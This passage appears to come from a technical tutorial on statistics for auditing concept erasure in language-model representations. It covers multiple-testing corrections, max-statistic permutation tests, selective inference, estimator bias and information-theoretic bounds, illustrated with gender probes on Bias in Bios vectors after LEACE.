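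The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most iα/m, and rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. The table shows the methods applied to invented p-values for 32 layers. Only the nine smallest matter here.

| Rank | p-value | Holm's threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
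|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 |
| 3 | 0.00160 | 0.00167 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0017 | 0.0063 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 0.0078 |
| 6 | 0.0085 | 0.0019 | 0.0094 |
| 7 | 0.0112 | 0.0019 | 0.0109 |
| 8 | 0.0120 | 0.0020 | 0.0125 |
| 9 | 0.0900 | 0.0021 | 0.0141 |

Bonferroni's method selects two layers, because the third-smallest p-value is just above 0.05/32, or 0.00156. Holm's method selects three, and Benjamini–Hochberg selects eight. The seventh-smallest p-value is above its own threshold, but Benjamini–Hochberg includes that layer because the eighth-smallest is below its threshold.

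A layer that misses the threshold may still leak, and may not differ much from one that passes. The third and fourth layers in the table have almost the same p-value, but only one passes Holm's test.

In the running example, each layer has 40 probes, so each layer's p-value has to account for picking the best of 40. The auditor could multiply the layer's smallest p-value by 40 before applying any of the three methods.

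The correction also depends on which hypotheses the auditor counts as one family. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model that predicts protein structures, to find the pockets where other molecules bind. They compared four groups of proteins using three sets of features, which gave 18 comparisons. Nine were significant after Holm's correction, and all nine involved the same group. The researchers had fixed the family at 18 before seeing the results. Correcting only for the comparisons involving that group would have been another form of selection.

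Bonferroni's and Holm's methods remain valid when probes are similar, but they become stricter than necessary. If all 1,280 probes made identical predictions, the right threshold would be 54.1%, but Bonferroni's would still be 59.9%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method's usual guarantee requires independent p-values or a certain kind of positive dependence, and it limits only the average proportion of findings that are false over many audits. When neighbouring layers share errors, most audits of a perfect eraser produce no false findings, but a few produce a long run of them.

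### The max-statistic permutation test

The auditor can measure the effect of the search directly by repeating it on labels that have no connection to the biographies. The max-statistic test, which Westfall and Young introduced in 1993, does this as follows:

1. Run the whole search with the real labels and record the best score, T.
2. Shuffle the gender labels among the biographies. Use the same shuffled labels for every layer and every probe.
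3. Run the whole search again, including any training, tuning and selection that uses the labels, and record the best score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled searches. Count how many of their best scores are at least T.
5. Compute p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

The best scores from the shuffled searches form the selection-aware null. If gender has no connection with the vectors, the real order of the labels is one of B + 1 equally likely orders. T is then equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 best scores, apart from ties, so p is 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of such audits. The 1 in the formula counts the real order and keeps p above zero.

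A significance test needs more than one shuffle. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) used one shuffle per comparison to judge whether probes could distinguish a language model's correct answers about 42 athletes from its wrong ones. The best shuffled AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 over 11 comparisons, partly because the mix of correct and wrong answers also varied. Brzezinka therefore treated even a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 as only suggestive.

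The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. If the auditor instead computed a separate permutation p-value for each of the 1,280 probes and then applied Bonferroni's method, the auditor would need at least 25,599 shuffles for any probe to pass.

### Why correlation between layers lowers the threshold

Using the same shuffled labels for every layer preserves the correlation between the probes' scores. If two layers contain nearly the same vectors, their probes get nearly the same score in each shuffle, so the second layer adds little to the maximum. If the auditor shuffled separately for each layer, the scores would vary independently and the threshold would be almost as high as Bonferroni's.

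The table shows the gain when every pair of guessing probes has a correlation of 0.9. The last two columns give the chance that a probe with a true accuracy of 60% passes.

| Probes | Bonferroni threshold | Max-statistic threshold | 60% probe passes Bonferroni | 60% probe passes max-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 99% | 99% |
| 32 | 57.4% | 55.6% | 86% | 96% |
| 1,280 | 59.9% | 56.5% | 52% | 92% |

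When 1,280 probes are only guessing, a correlation of 0.9 between their scores cuts the best probe's expected margin above chance by about two thirds. But the significance threshold falls only from 59.9% to 56.5%, because it has to allow for audits in which chance raises all the scores together.

Both corrections can detect a leak more often than held-out selection, because they use all 400 biographies. Suppose one probe has a true accuracy of 60% and the rest guess independently. Bonferroni's method rejects the global null in about 54% of audits, compared with about 32% for held-out selection on two halves. If every probe has a true accuracy of 55% and all the correlations are 0.9, the max-statistic test detects the leak about two thirds of the time, compared with 36% for held-out selection. But held-out selection also gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy, whereas the permutation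 test gives only a p-value.

The max-statistic test can also show which layers leak. The auditor records each layer's best score in every shuffle, takes the highest over all the layers, and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima as a threshold for every layer. The auditor marks the layers that score above the threshold as leaking, removes them from the shuffled results, recomputes the threshold and tests the rest again, until no more layers exceed it. This is Holm's procedure with thresholds that reflect the correlations in the data.

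### Making the shuffles affordable

With 1,280 candidates, 1,000 shuffled searches could require training 1.28 million probes. The auditor in the running example can avoid this retraining because she trains the probes on one set of biographies and scores them on another 400. The 400 test labels affect only the scoring and the choice of winner, so she can shuffle just those labels. For each shuffle, she compares the stored predictions of all 1,280 probes with the shuffled labels and records the highest accuracy. This works only if she decided which probes to train before seeing any of their test scores.

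Cross-validation is more demanding, because each label helps to train the probes that predict the other folds. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes a shortcut for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Let X contain the training vectors, one per row, and let y contain their labels, coded as 1 and −1. Ridge regression chooses the weights

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ y

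where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. If X* contains the vectors in the test fold, the predictions are

X*w = [X*(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ] y

The matrix in square brackets doesn't depend on the labels, so the auditor computes it once for each layer and fold and multiplies it by each set of shuffled labels. This gives exactly the same result as retraining the probe. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 examples, 24 layers and five folds would take seconds on a laptop, once the vectors are available.

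If the auditor uses the labels to choose λ, every shuffle has to repeat that choice. This still takes little compute, because the auditor can store one matrix for each value of λ. Logistic regression and MLPs don't allow this shortcut, because their predictions are not linear in the labels, and MLPs matter more after a linear erasure. Kernel ridge regression is a nonlinear alternative whose predictions are linear in the labels, so an auditor can use the same shortcut to search for some nonlinear leaks.

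Keeping the fitted probes fixed under cross-validation would take even less computation, but it can produce more false positives. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, resampling the examples without refitting the probes gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2% to 2.5% for the permutation test, which refits them.

### A correction covers only the search it repeats

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the effect of leaving the selection out of the shuffles. Alve simulated data from 40 people with no real effect, selected the best-performing of eight methods, and tested it at the 5% level. The test found an effect in 24% of the simulated datasets when each shuffle refitted only the selected method, and in 4% when each shuffle repeated the selection. Each rate is uncertain because it comes from only about 25 datasets, but theory also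 predicts more false positives when the shuffles leave out the selection.

Alve also compared the two kinds of shuffle on real data, using wrist-motion recordings to distinguish 23 people with depression from 32 without. Over the same 23 shuffles, the 95th percentile of the AUROC was 0.676 for one fixed method and 0.715 when the best method was selected for each shuffle. No shuffle reached the observed AUROC of 0.928, so both tests gave a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042. Correcting for the selection raised the threshold by about 0.04 but did not change the conclusion. The same correction could change the conclusion of an erasure audit in which the best AUROC is 0.70.

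Brzezinka's main experiment also had a large margin. It tested whether four Polish language models from the Bielik family represent famous names differently from invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a linear probe on every layer to distinguish 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones, and reported the best layer. Across the four models, the best AUROCs were between 0.990 and 1.000. Brzezinka then shuffled the labels 1,000 times, choosing the best layer again each time. The 95th percentile of the best shuffled AUROC was between 0.721 and 0.742. With held-out layer selection, the average AUROC was still 0.977 to 0.993.

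The thresholds in that study are higher than Bonferroni's method would suggest. For an AUROC on 42 positive and 42 negative examples, the textbook standard error is 0.063. Brzezinka reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, and correcting for both this choice and the number of layers gives Bonferroni thresholds of only 0.70 to 0.71. The study's thresholds are probably higher because cross-validated scores on small datasets vary more than the textbook formula implies. Repeating the whole procedure on shuffled labels captures this extra variation.

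Brzezinka also tested two measures that need no training and summarise how much a layer's activity is concentrated in a few neurons. The shuffles repeated the choice of layer and measure, and gave thresholds of 0.701 to 0.715. The measures also depended on a limit for clipping extreme activations. Brzezinka tried four limits on the smallest model, and the one used in the study gave the highest score, an AUROC of 0.944. The best scores under the other three were between 0.89 and 0.91. The shuffles did not repeat this choice, so the thresholds don't correct for it. The finding holds because all four scores are far above the thresholds, but an auditor could not ignore such a choice if the best score were just above the threshold.

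Braun's study shows how omitting a step from a significance test can change its conclusion. Braun used probes to test whether language models had seen particular texts during training, and subtracted a baseline to allow for ordinary differences between the two sets of texts being compared. The permutation tests treated this baseline as known, although Braun had estimated it from a random split of the data. In one test, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline.

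Even the way an auditor divides the data into folds can affect the significance test. Alve balanced the folds so that each had a similar mix of labels, and at first kept the same folds for every shuffle. The shuffled AUROCs then averaged 0.471 instead of 0.5, which made the observed score look more unusual than it was. Building new folds from each set of shuffled labels brought the average close to 0.5. Alve's rule is to repeat every step that uses the labels for each shuffle.

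### Which labels may trade places

The test assumes that every order of the labels would be equally likely if the concept were gone. All biographies of the same person have the same gender label, so the auditor should shuffle labels between people and keep each person's biographies together. In Alve's simulations with no real effect, tests that treated repeated recordings of the same person as independent gave false positives 70% to 80% of the time. Shuffling by person reduced this to between 2.5% and 10%.

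If the examples come in matched pairs, the auditor can randomly swap the labels within each pair. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used 45 pairs of sentences, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in a small language model. It repeated the search over the model's layers after each of 200 rounds of random swaps. The best AUROC in each round averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. With the real labels it was 0.938, higher than in all 200 rounds, so the p-value was 1/201.

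The choice of shuffle also determines which claim the auditor tests. Most nurses in *Bias in Bios* are women, so a probe that only recognises nurses can predict gender better than chance. An auditor who shuffles gender labels across all the biographies will count this as a leak. Shuffling them only within each occupation preserves the link between gender and occupation, so the auditor tests whether the vectors reveal anything about gender beyond what occupation does.

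### Requiring several layers in a row

Some researchers guard against chance results by requiring several consecutive layers to pass. For example, they may report that a concept becomes detectable at the first of three consecutive layers whose scores exceed a 5% threshold. If 48 layers were independent, three in a row would pass by chance in only about 0.5% of audits. But the scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, so when one layer passes by chance, the next is more likely to pass too.

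Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured how often layers pass a significance test by chance in a protein model with 48 layers. They shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times, used each shuffle at every layer, and set a separate 5% threshold for each layer. They then tested each shuffled run against thresholds computed from the other 99. At least one layer passed in about 70% of the runs, three in a row passed in 12% to 17%, and five in a row passed in 4% to 7%.

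They also simulated a weak signal that started at stage 20 of 65. When neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9, the three-layer rule placed the start at stage 1, which is 19 stages too early, while the five-layer rule placed it correctly. When the stages were independent, the three-layer rule was only two stages late.

A run of five layers gave roughly the right error rate for this model, but a model with more layers or stronger correlations between them might need a longer run. Auditors can find the right length for their own models by applying the rule to shuffled labels, as long as they use the same shuffle at every layer. Separate shuffles would remove the correlation between layers and greatly understate the error rate of a three-layer rule.

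Such a rule also reduces the power of a test for whether a concept is present. An eraser might fail at only one or two layers, perhaps because of a bug, and a rule that requires a run of five layers would miss that leak however high the scores were. The max-statistic test can detect a leak at a single layer. A rule about runs is better suited to finding the depth at which a concept appears.

### Labels that the eraser has already used

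An erasure audit can invalidate the permutation test in a way that ordinary probing does not. Suppose the engineer fits LEACE to 2,000 biographies, and the auditor runs cross-validation and the max-statistic test on the same biographies. LEACE has made the average vectors of men and women identical under the real labels, but under shuffled labels the two averages differ a little by chance. The real assignment of labels is therefore very unusual, and the labels are not exchangeable even if the erased vectors contain no information about gender.

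In the earlier example with 768 independent coordinates, a simple linear probe had an expected accuracy of 11% under the real labels, but it would average about 50% under shuffled labels. Almost every shuffle would score higher than the real labels, so the p-value would be close to 1. The test could easily miss a real leak on new biographies.

The same mistake can also make a perfect eraser appear to fail. If the auditor reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, a score far below 0.5 becomes one far above it, while the shuffled scores stay close to 0.5. The p-value is then very small. More shuffles would not help in either case, because the eraser has already used the real labels.

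The safest remedy is again to test on biographies that the engineer did not use to fit the eraser. If the erasure removed gender, every order of their gender labels is equally likely, because the eraser does not depend on those labels.

When there is too little data for this, the auditor can treat the eraser as part of the search. For each shuffle, they refit the eraser to the original vectors with the shuffled labels, apply it, and then train and select the probes as before. This follows Alve's rule, and the shuffled scores will have the same downward bias as the real score. The auditor needs the original vectors and the engineer's code, and each shuffle takes as much computation as a new erasure.

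Refitting also gives a weaker guarantee than new data. Strictly, it tests the hypothesis that gender was unrelated to the vectors before the erasure, which is almost always false. To read the result as a test of the erasure, the auditor has to assume that erasing a strongly encoded concept leaves the same kind of noise as erasing random labels. This assumption is plausible for LEACE with a linear probe, because the size of LEACE's remnant depends mainly on the number of coordinates and examples. It is less certain for an eraser that trains a neural network, which may distort the vectors more when the concept is strongly encoded.

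### Conditioning on the selection

A permutation test can show that at least one probe beats chance, but the auditor may also want to know how accurate the winning probe is. The auditor can estimate this from the same data using conditional selective inference, which controls the error rate among the hypotheses that researchers choose to test. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) set out this principle in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*.

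They illustrate it with scientists who measure many effects, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those whose estimates are above 1 or below −1. The usual 5% test rejects when an estimate is more than 1.96 from zero, but it wrongly rejects 16% of the true null hypotheses that the scientists select. Reducing that rate to 5% requires a cutoff of 2.41. The cutoff is higher because every selected estimate is more than 1 from zero, so that distance alone is not evidence of an effect.

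The same reasoning applies to the winning probe, whose score must be higher than the runner-up's. Andrews and colleagues assume that the scores follow a normal distribution with known variances and correlations. If the scores are independent, then given which probe won and what the runner-up scored, the winner's score follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The confidence interval contains the true accuracies that would make the observed score unsurprising under this truncated distribution.

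The result depends heavily on the winner's margin over the runner-up. Suppose the winner classified 236 of the 400 biographies correctly, or 59%, and the runner-up 234. If the scores are independent, the method's central estimate of the winner's true accuracy is 50.8%, and the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 63%. The lower limit is absurd for a probe, and arises because a score just above the runner-up's is compatible with almost any lower accuracy. If the winner scored 65% and the runner-up 52%, the correction would make almost no difference, and the interval would be the usual 60% to 70%.

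After a good erasure, the best probes are likely to have similar scores, which is when these intervals are widest. Andrews and colleagues found that a simpler method does better there. It widens the candidates' ordinary intervals until there is a 95% probability that all of them contain their true values. For 1,280 independent probes, the interval extends about 10.3 percentage points on either side, so a winner with 59% gets an interval from 49% to 69%. Andrews and colleagues also propose a hybrid that limits how wide the conditional interval can become and still performs well when one candidate is clearly ahead. The hybrid's coverage holds on average over the probes that might have won, rather than separately for each possible winner.

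Widening an interval equally on both sides is inefficient, because it leaves the interval centred on an inflated score. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, simulated 100 independent scores with the same true mean and picked the winner after adding random noise to each. They compared intervals that accounted for this noisy selection with symmetric intervals around the winner's original score. The symmetric intervals were wider on average, even at the narrowest width that could achieve the required coverage, which can't be computed without knowing the truth. Adding noise keeps the selection from using all the information in the data and leaves some for estimation, much as a held-out set does. As with a held-out set, the drawback is that noisier selection picks weaker probes.

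Fithian and colleagues show that, under general conditions, conditioning only on the selection can be more powerful than splitting the data, because splitting discards information in the selection half that could still improve the estimate. The method is harder to apply to probes because accuracies on 400 biographies are only roughly normal, and the auditor has to estimate the correlations between the winner and 1,279 other probes from the same 400 examples. If the auditor reports the winner only when it passes a significance test, the calculation must also condition on passing that test. The auditor must also state the exact rule that produced the winner. Someone who chose layer 17 because a plot looked promising has no rule to condition on, and would have to test that layer on new biographies.

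## Why an absence claim is about the strongest probe

The corrections described so far stop an auditor from mistaking a lucky probe for a leak. An auditor who wants to declare gender erased runs the opposite risk of failing to find a probe that can recover it. Raising the threshold for the best score increases this risk, because fewer real leaks exceed it.

### One success outweighs many failures

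One probe that beats chance is enough for the presence claim, but the absence claim holds only if every probe stays within the margin. Every probe does so exactly when the strongest one does, so with a margin of 5 points the absence claim is max θₖ ≤ 0.55.

The average over probes is therefore the wrong summary. If one MLP has a true accuracy of 90% and the other 1,279 probes have the chance accuracy of 50%, the average is 50.03%. Anyone who wanted to know a person's gender would use only the MLP.

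Testing one default probe isn't enough to support an absence claim. Akbari and colleagues criticise earlier studies for testing erasers only against the default MLP in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. They trained an MLP with three seeds and a support vector machine with seven settings, and reported the highest of the ten accuracies. In one case the MLPs were at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. Reporting the highest score inflates it, but this makes a false absence claim less likely, and the inflation is small with enough data. On 99,335 test biographies, picking the best of ten equally good probes adds at most about 0.25 percentage points.

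Braun notes that when a linear probe fails, the auditor learns only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Held-out scores are too low and raw maxima too high

The auditor doesn't know the strongest probe's true accuracy, but can estimate it by held-out selection or by taking the highest score on all the data. On average, the held-out score is too low and the highest score is too high:

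E[θ_w] ≤ max θₖ ≤ E[max θ̂ₖ]

Here w is the probe that wins on the selection half, and its held-out score has expected value E[θ_w]. The winner's true accuracy cannot exceed that of the strongest candidate, so its average cannot either, which proves the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand inequality, let s be the strongest probe. In every test set, the highest observed score is at least the score of s, so the expected highest score is at least E[θ̂ₛ], which equals θₛ, the true accuracy of s. Neither step requires the probes to be independent.

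van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves both inequalities and shows when they are strict. The held-out score is too low on average whenever there is some chance of selecting a weaker probe. The raw maximum is too high whenever there is some chance that a strongest probe will not come first. For normally distributed scores, no estimator is unbiased for every possible set of true accuracies, so no correction can remove the problem entirely.

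The table shows the expected values for independent probes scored on 400 biographies, or on two halves of 200 for held-out selection.

| Probes | Held-out score | Strongest probe's true accuracy | Highest score on all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, all guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| 32, one at 57% and the rest guessing | 53.3% | 57.0% | 57.4% |
| 32, one at 65% and the rest guessing | 64.6% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
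| 1,280, one at 60% and the rest guessing | 53.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |

With a limit of 55%, both the highest score and the held-out score can lead to the wrong verdict. When all 32 probes perform at chance, the absence claim is true, but the highest score averages slightly above the limit. When one probe has a true accuracy of 57%, the absence claim is false, but the held-out score averages only 53.3%, because the strong probe scores highest on the selection half less than half the time. A high held-out score is still good evidence that the concept is present, but a low one is poor evidence that it is absent.

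Averaging over many random splits makes the held-out score more stable but doesn't raise its expected value. Selecting on a larger share of the biographies reduces the bias, though it also makes the score noisier. Van Hasselt simulated the same trade-off for a website estimating the click rates of advertisements. With 30 advertisements whose true rates ranged from 2% to 5%, even the least biased form of cross-validation had a larger bias than the raw maximum. With 1,000 equally good advertisements and 100 visitors for each, the raw maximum was more than 15 percentage points too high.

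van Hasselt recommends computing both estimates and trusting them more when they are close. The truth often lies between them, but the midpoint is not a reliable guess. In the table, the true value equals the held-out average when every probe guesses, and is close to the raw maximum when one probe stands out.

One of van Hasselt's examples doesn't quite fit the theory. A support vector machine had a true error rate of 50% on artificial data. The best setting had an apparent error rate of 41.7%, while nested cross-validation gave 54.2%. Van Hasselt attributes the extra 4.2 points to selecting inferior settings. But if there was nothing to learn, every setting was equally good and, by van Hasselt's theorem, selection could not have lowered the estimate of accuracy. A more likely cause is that removing an example from balanced data leaves more training examples of the other class, which biases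 the classifier towards the wrong answer.

The raw maximum is a cautious estimate only for the probes the auditor tried. An absence claim about all MLPs with up to two hidden layers also covers MLPs with settings the auditor did not try, and one of them may do better than every candidate. Even a long search within one family can miss the relevant probe. After LEACE, an auditor could train thousands of linear probes on the BERT biographies and find that the best one beats chance only through selection optimism, although MLPs can still predict gender.

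### The best that any classifier could do

For a given set of erased vectors, there is a limit that no classifier of any kind can exceed. Suppose that half the people are women, and that a classifier answers "female" whenever a vector falls in some region A. Let F(A) be the share of women whose vectors fall in A, and M(A) the share of men. The classifier is right about the women inside A and the men outside it, so its accuracy is

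½F(A) + ½(1 − M(A)) = ½ + ½(F(A) − M(A))

The largest possible value of F(A) − M(A), over all regions, is the total variation distance between the women's and the men's distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The best possible accuracy is therefore

½ + ½ × (total variation distance)

The classifier that reaches this limit predicts "female" wherever a vector is more likely among women than among men. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) and *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) use this limit to study how much a representation reveals about a sensitive attribute.

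Linear guardedness puts no useful limit on this distance. In the earlier example of a linearly guarded representation, every man had the value 0 and every woman had −1 or 9. No man has the same value as any woman, so the total variation distance is 1 and the rule "female unless the value is 0" is always right.

Every trained probe corresponds to one region A, so its true accuracy gives only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. Calculating the best possible accuracy would require the full distributions of the vectors, which often have hundreds of dimensions. Jovanović and colleagues and *Fair Normalizing Flows* avoid this problem by designing encoders whose output is easier to analyse. An auditor given an ordinary eraser has to search for strong probes or find another way to bound the accuracy they could reach.

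The accuracy of the strongest probe also limits how unfairly any system that uses the vectors can treat the two groups. Suppose a recruitment system invites 60% of the men and 50% of the women to interview. Its decisions can be used as a probe that predicts "male" for everyone invited and "female" for everyone else. On a balanced sample, this probe would be right for 60% of the men and 50% of the women, or 55% overall. In general, a gap of Δ between the invitation rates gives a probe with an accuracy of ½ + Δ/2. If no classifier can exceed 55%, the gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points, whatever system the recruiter trains. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves a similar limit on differences in error rates, using a probe that also receives the correct answer to the recruiter's task. The average accuracy of a set of probes would not set such a limit.

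### V-information and the class of predictors

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the erased representation and the concept. Mutual information measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the concept, on average. It is zero exactly when the total variation distance is zero, so this definition covers every possible classifier.

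For a real language model, this standard may be impossible to meet. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences the same vectors. If so, the vectors lose no information, and someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The same reasoning applies to many erasers. Removing one of 768 dimensions makes the vectors of two biographies identical only if they differed in that dimension alone. A classifier with an impractically large lookup table could still identify each biography and give the right gender. Akbari and colleagues make a related point about erasers that only rearrange vectors between groups. The concept is still there if someone can reverse the rearrangement.

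Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a more practical definition, V-information, which counts only the information that a stated class V of predictors can use. Their example is an intercepted coded message, which contains all the information in the original text but is useless to someone who cannot break the code.

Each predictor f in V gives a probability for each possible label, and its penalty on one example is −log f(c), where f(c) is the probability it gave to the true label c. Let H_V(C) be the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can achieve without seeing the vector, and H_V(C | X) the lowest they can achieve when they see it. The V-information from the vector X to the concept C is the difference:

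I_V(X → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | X)

With equal numbers of men and women and logarithms to base 2, H_V(C) is 1 bit for any class V that includes a predictor that always outputs "50% female". If some predictor in V always gives the true gender a probability of 0.9, its penalty is 0.15 bits, so the V-information is at least 0.85 bits. On the data used to fit LEACE, the V-information is exactly zero for logistic regression but can still be high for MLPs.

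V-information is never negative, and it is zero for every class if the vectors and the concept are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals mutual information. When one class contains another and both can give any constant answer, the larger class has at least as much V-information. An absence claim about all MLPs would therefore also cover the linear probes those MLPs can imitate, but if the claim is only about linear probes, an MLP might still recover the concept. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information and low V-information.

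Processing a vector can never increase its mutual information with the concept, but it can increase V-information, as decoding a message does. In the earlier example of a cluster inside a ring, a linear probe succeeds if it is given each vector's distance from the centre. A network's later layers also apply nonlinear functions, so linear probes may be able to find a concept at layer 17 that they cannot find at layer 16. Akbari and colleagues often found that their probes did better after they reduced the erased vectors to fewer dimensions.

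An absence claim also has to specify which score it is based on. In the example with the values 0, −1 and 9, the V-information for logistic regression is zero, but a linear rule can still be accurate.

A larger class of probes makes an absence claim stronger but harder to support. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated from a finite sample, but their guarantee loosens as the class becomes more complex. Even erasers meant to defeat every probe rely on some restriction in practice. Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence between the vectors and the concept is smooth, because sufficiently complicated functions can appear to link unrelated variables in a finite sample.

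### Can a probe be too strong?

If absence depends on the strongest probe, auditors should use the most powerful probes they can train. Much probing research has recommended the opposite. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that a representation encodes a linguistic property, or only that the probe has learned the task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context.

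For comparison, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary was randomly given one of 45 tags and kept it wherever it occurred. The tags had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
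|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that its small advantage in tagging might come from its greater capacity to memorise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies the same comparison to newer language models and, where an MLP is less selective than a linear probe, concludes that the MLP uses its extra capacity to fit spurious correlations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy.

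Control tasks give words random tags and use the same words and tags in the training and test data, so the control score measures how well a probe memorises. A permutation test instead shuffles the test labels, which breaks any link with the training data, so its scores show how well a probe can do by chance.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the advice to prefer simple probes. Their argument starts from the fact that a probe's average logarithmic penalty equals the uncertainty that truly remains once the vector is known, plus an extra amount for the probe's own errors. The extra amount, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. Therefore

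mutual information ≥ H(C) − (the probe's average penalty)

The better the probe, the closer this lower bound is to the true value, so researchers should always use the best probe available. Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's question a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task from the vectors only if the vectors contain the necessary information. They also object that the ideal probe for a control task only memorises, so choosing probes for selectivity penalises memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of it.

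Their own experiments show how much a careful search can miss. For each of 11 languages, they trained 50 MLPs with random settings to predict parts of speech from BERT, chose the one with the lowest penalty on validation data and reported its penalty on test data. They did the same with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. A BERT vector should contain at least as much information, since it also identifies the word. But in six of the 11 languages, the probes extracted less from BERT. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so the best of the 50 BERT probes apparently missed at least 0.13 bits of available information. An auditor who trains 50 MLPs and finds nothing may also have missed information that is present.

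Later work has narrowed the disagreement between the two sides. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control for what a probe can learn by itself. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, accept that accuracy alone is a poor guide to a representation, because a perfect probe would reveal only what was in the original sentence. But they found that choosing the simplest probes also leads to absurd results, because vectors that merely identify each word then seemed to encode more grammar than BERT's. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity and comparing the best results at each level of complexity. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe memorises shuffled training labels.

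Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, present software that draws such plots and advise trusting differences more when they persist across many levels of complexity. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, argue that these remedies do not remove the underlying trade-off, and recommend adding measures that require no trained classifier. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats the value of nonlinear probes as settled and examines which families are principled.

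### What an attacker could recover

Hewitt and Liang wanted to learn how a language model represents grammar, so it mattered whether a probe's accuracy came mostly from the model's representations or from what the probe itself had learned. This distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who wants to infer people's gender from erased vectors. If an MLP predicts gender correctly for new people, the erasure has failed to protect them, however much the MLP had to learn.

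A powerful probe also cannot create a leak. If the erased vectors have the same distribution for men and women, every classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced population, however many parameters it has. Memorising the training biographies doesn't help it classify people who are not in them. A probe can still appear to succeed because the same people are in the training and test data, or because it was chosen from many probes for a score that was high by chance, but auditors can correct both problems without restricting themselves to weak probes.

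Control tasks add little in this setting. Suppose that every biography describes a different person and that the auditor assigns genders at random. No probe can then predict the random genders of new people, so every probe scores about 50% on the control task. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points, so it ranks the probes in the same order as accuracy. If the auditor instead preferred the probes that memorise their training data least, the audit could end up with only linear probes, which cannot find what remains after LEACE. Even for grammar, Hewitt and Liang accept MLPs when a simpler probe misses something. On the harder task of finding which word another word depends on, an MLP scored 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%.

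Pimentel and colleagues' argument for the best-performing probe is therefore right when the concern is an attacker. Jovanović and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about organisations that publish supposedly fair representations. The publisher cannot control which classifiers other people train, so a guarantee for one family of classifiers offers no protection against the rest.

The auditor still has to decide what resources to assume the attacker has. Cryptographers usually assume limited computing power, but in an erasure audit the number of labelled examples matters too. A probe trained on 1,600 biographies may do much worse than the same kind of probe trained on all 397,340 in the public *Bias in Bios* dataset. An audit that gives its probes less data or tuning than a real attacker would use will underestimate the leak.

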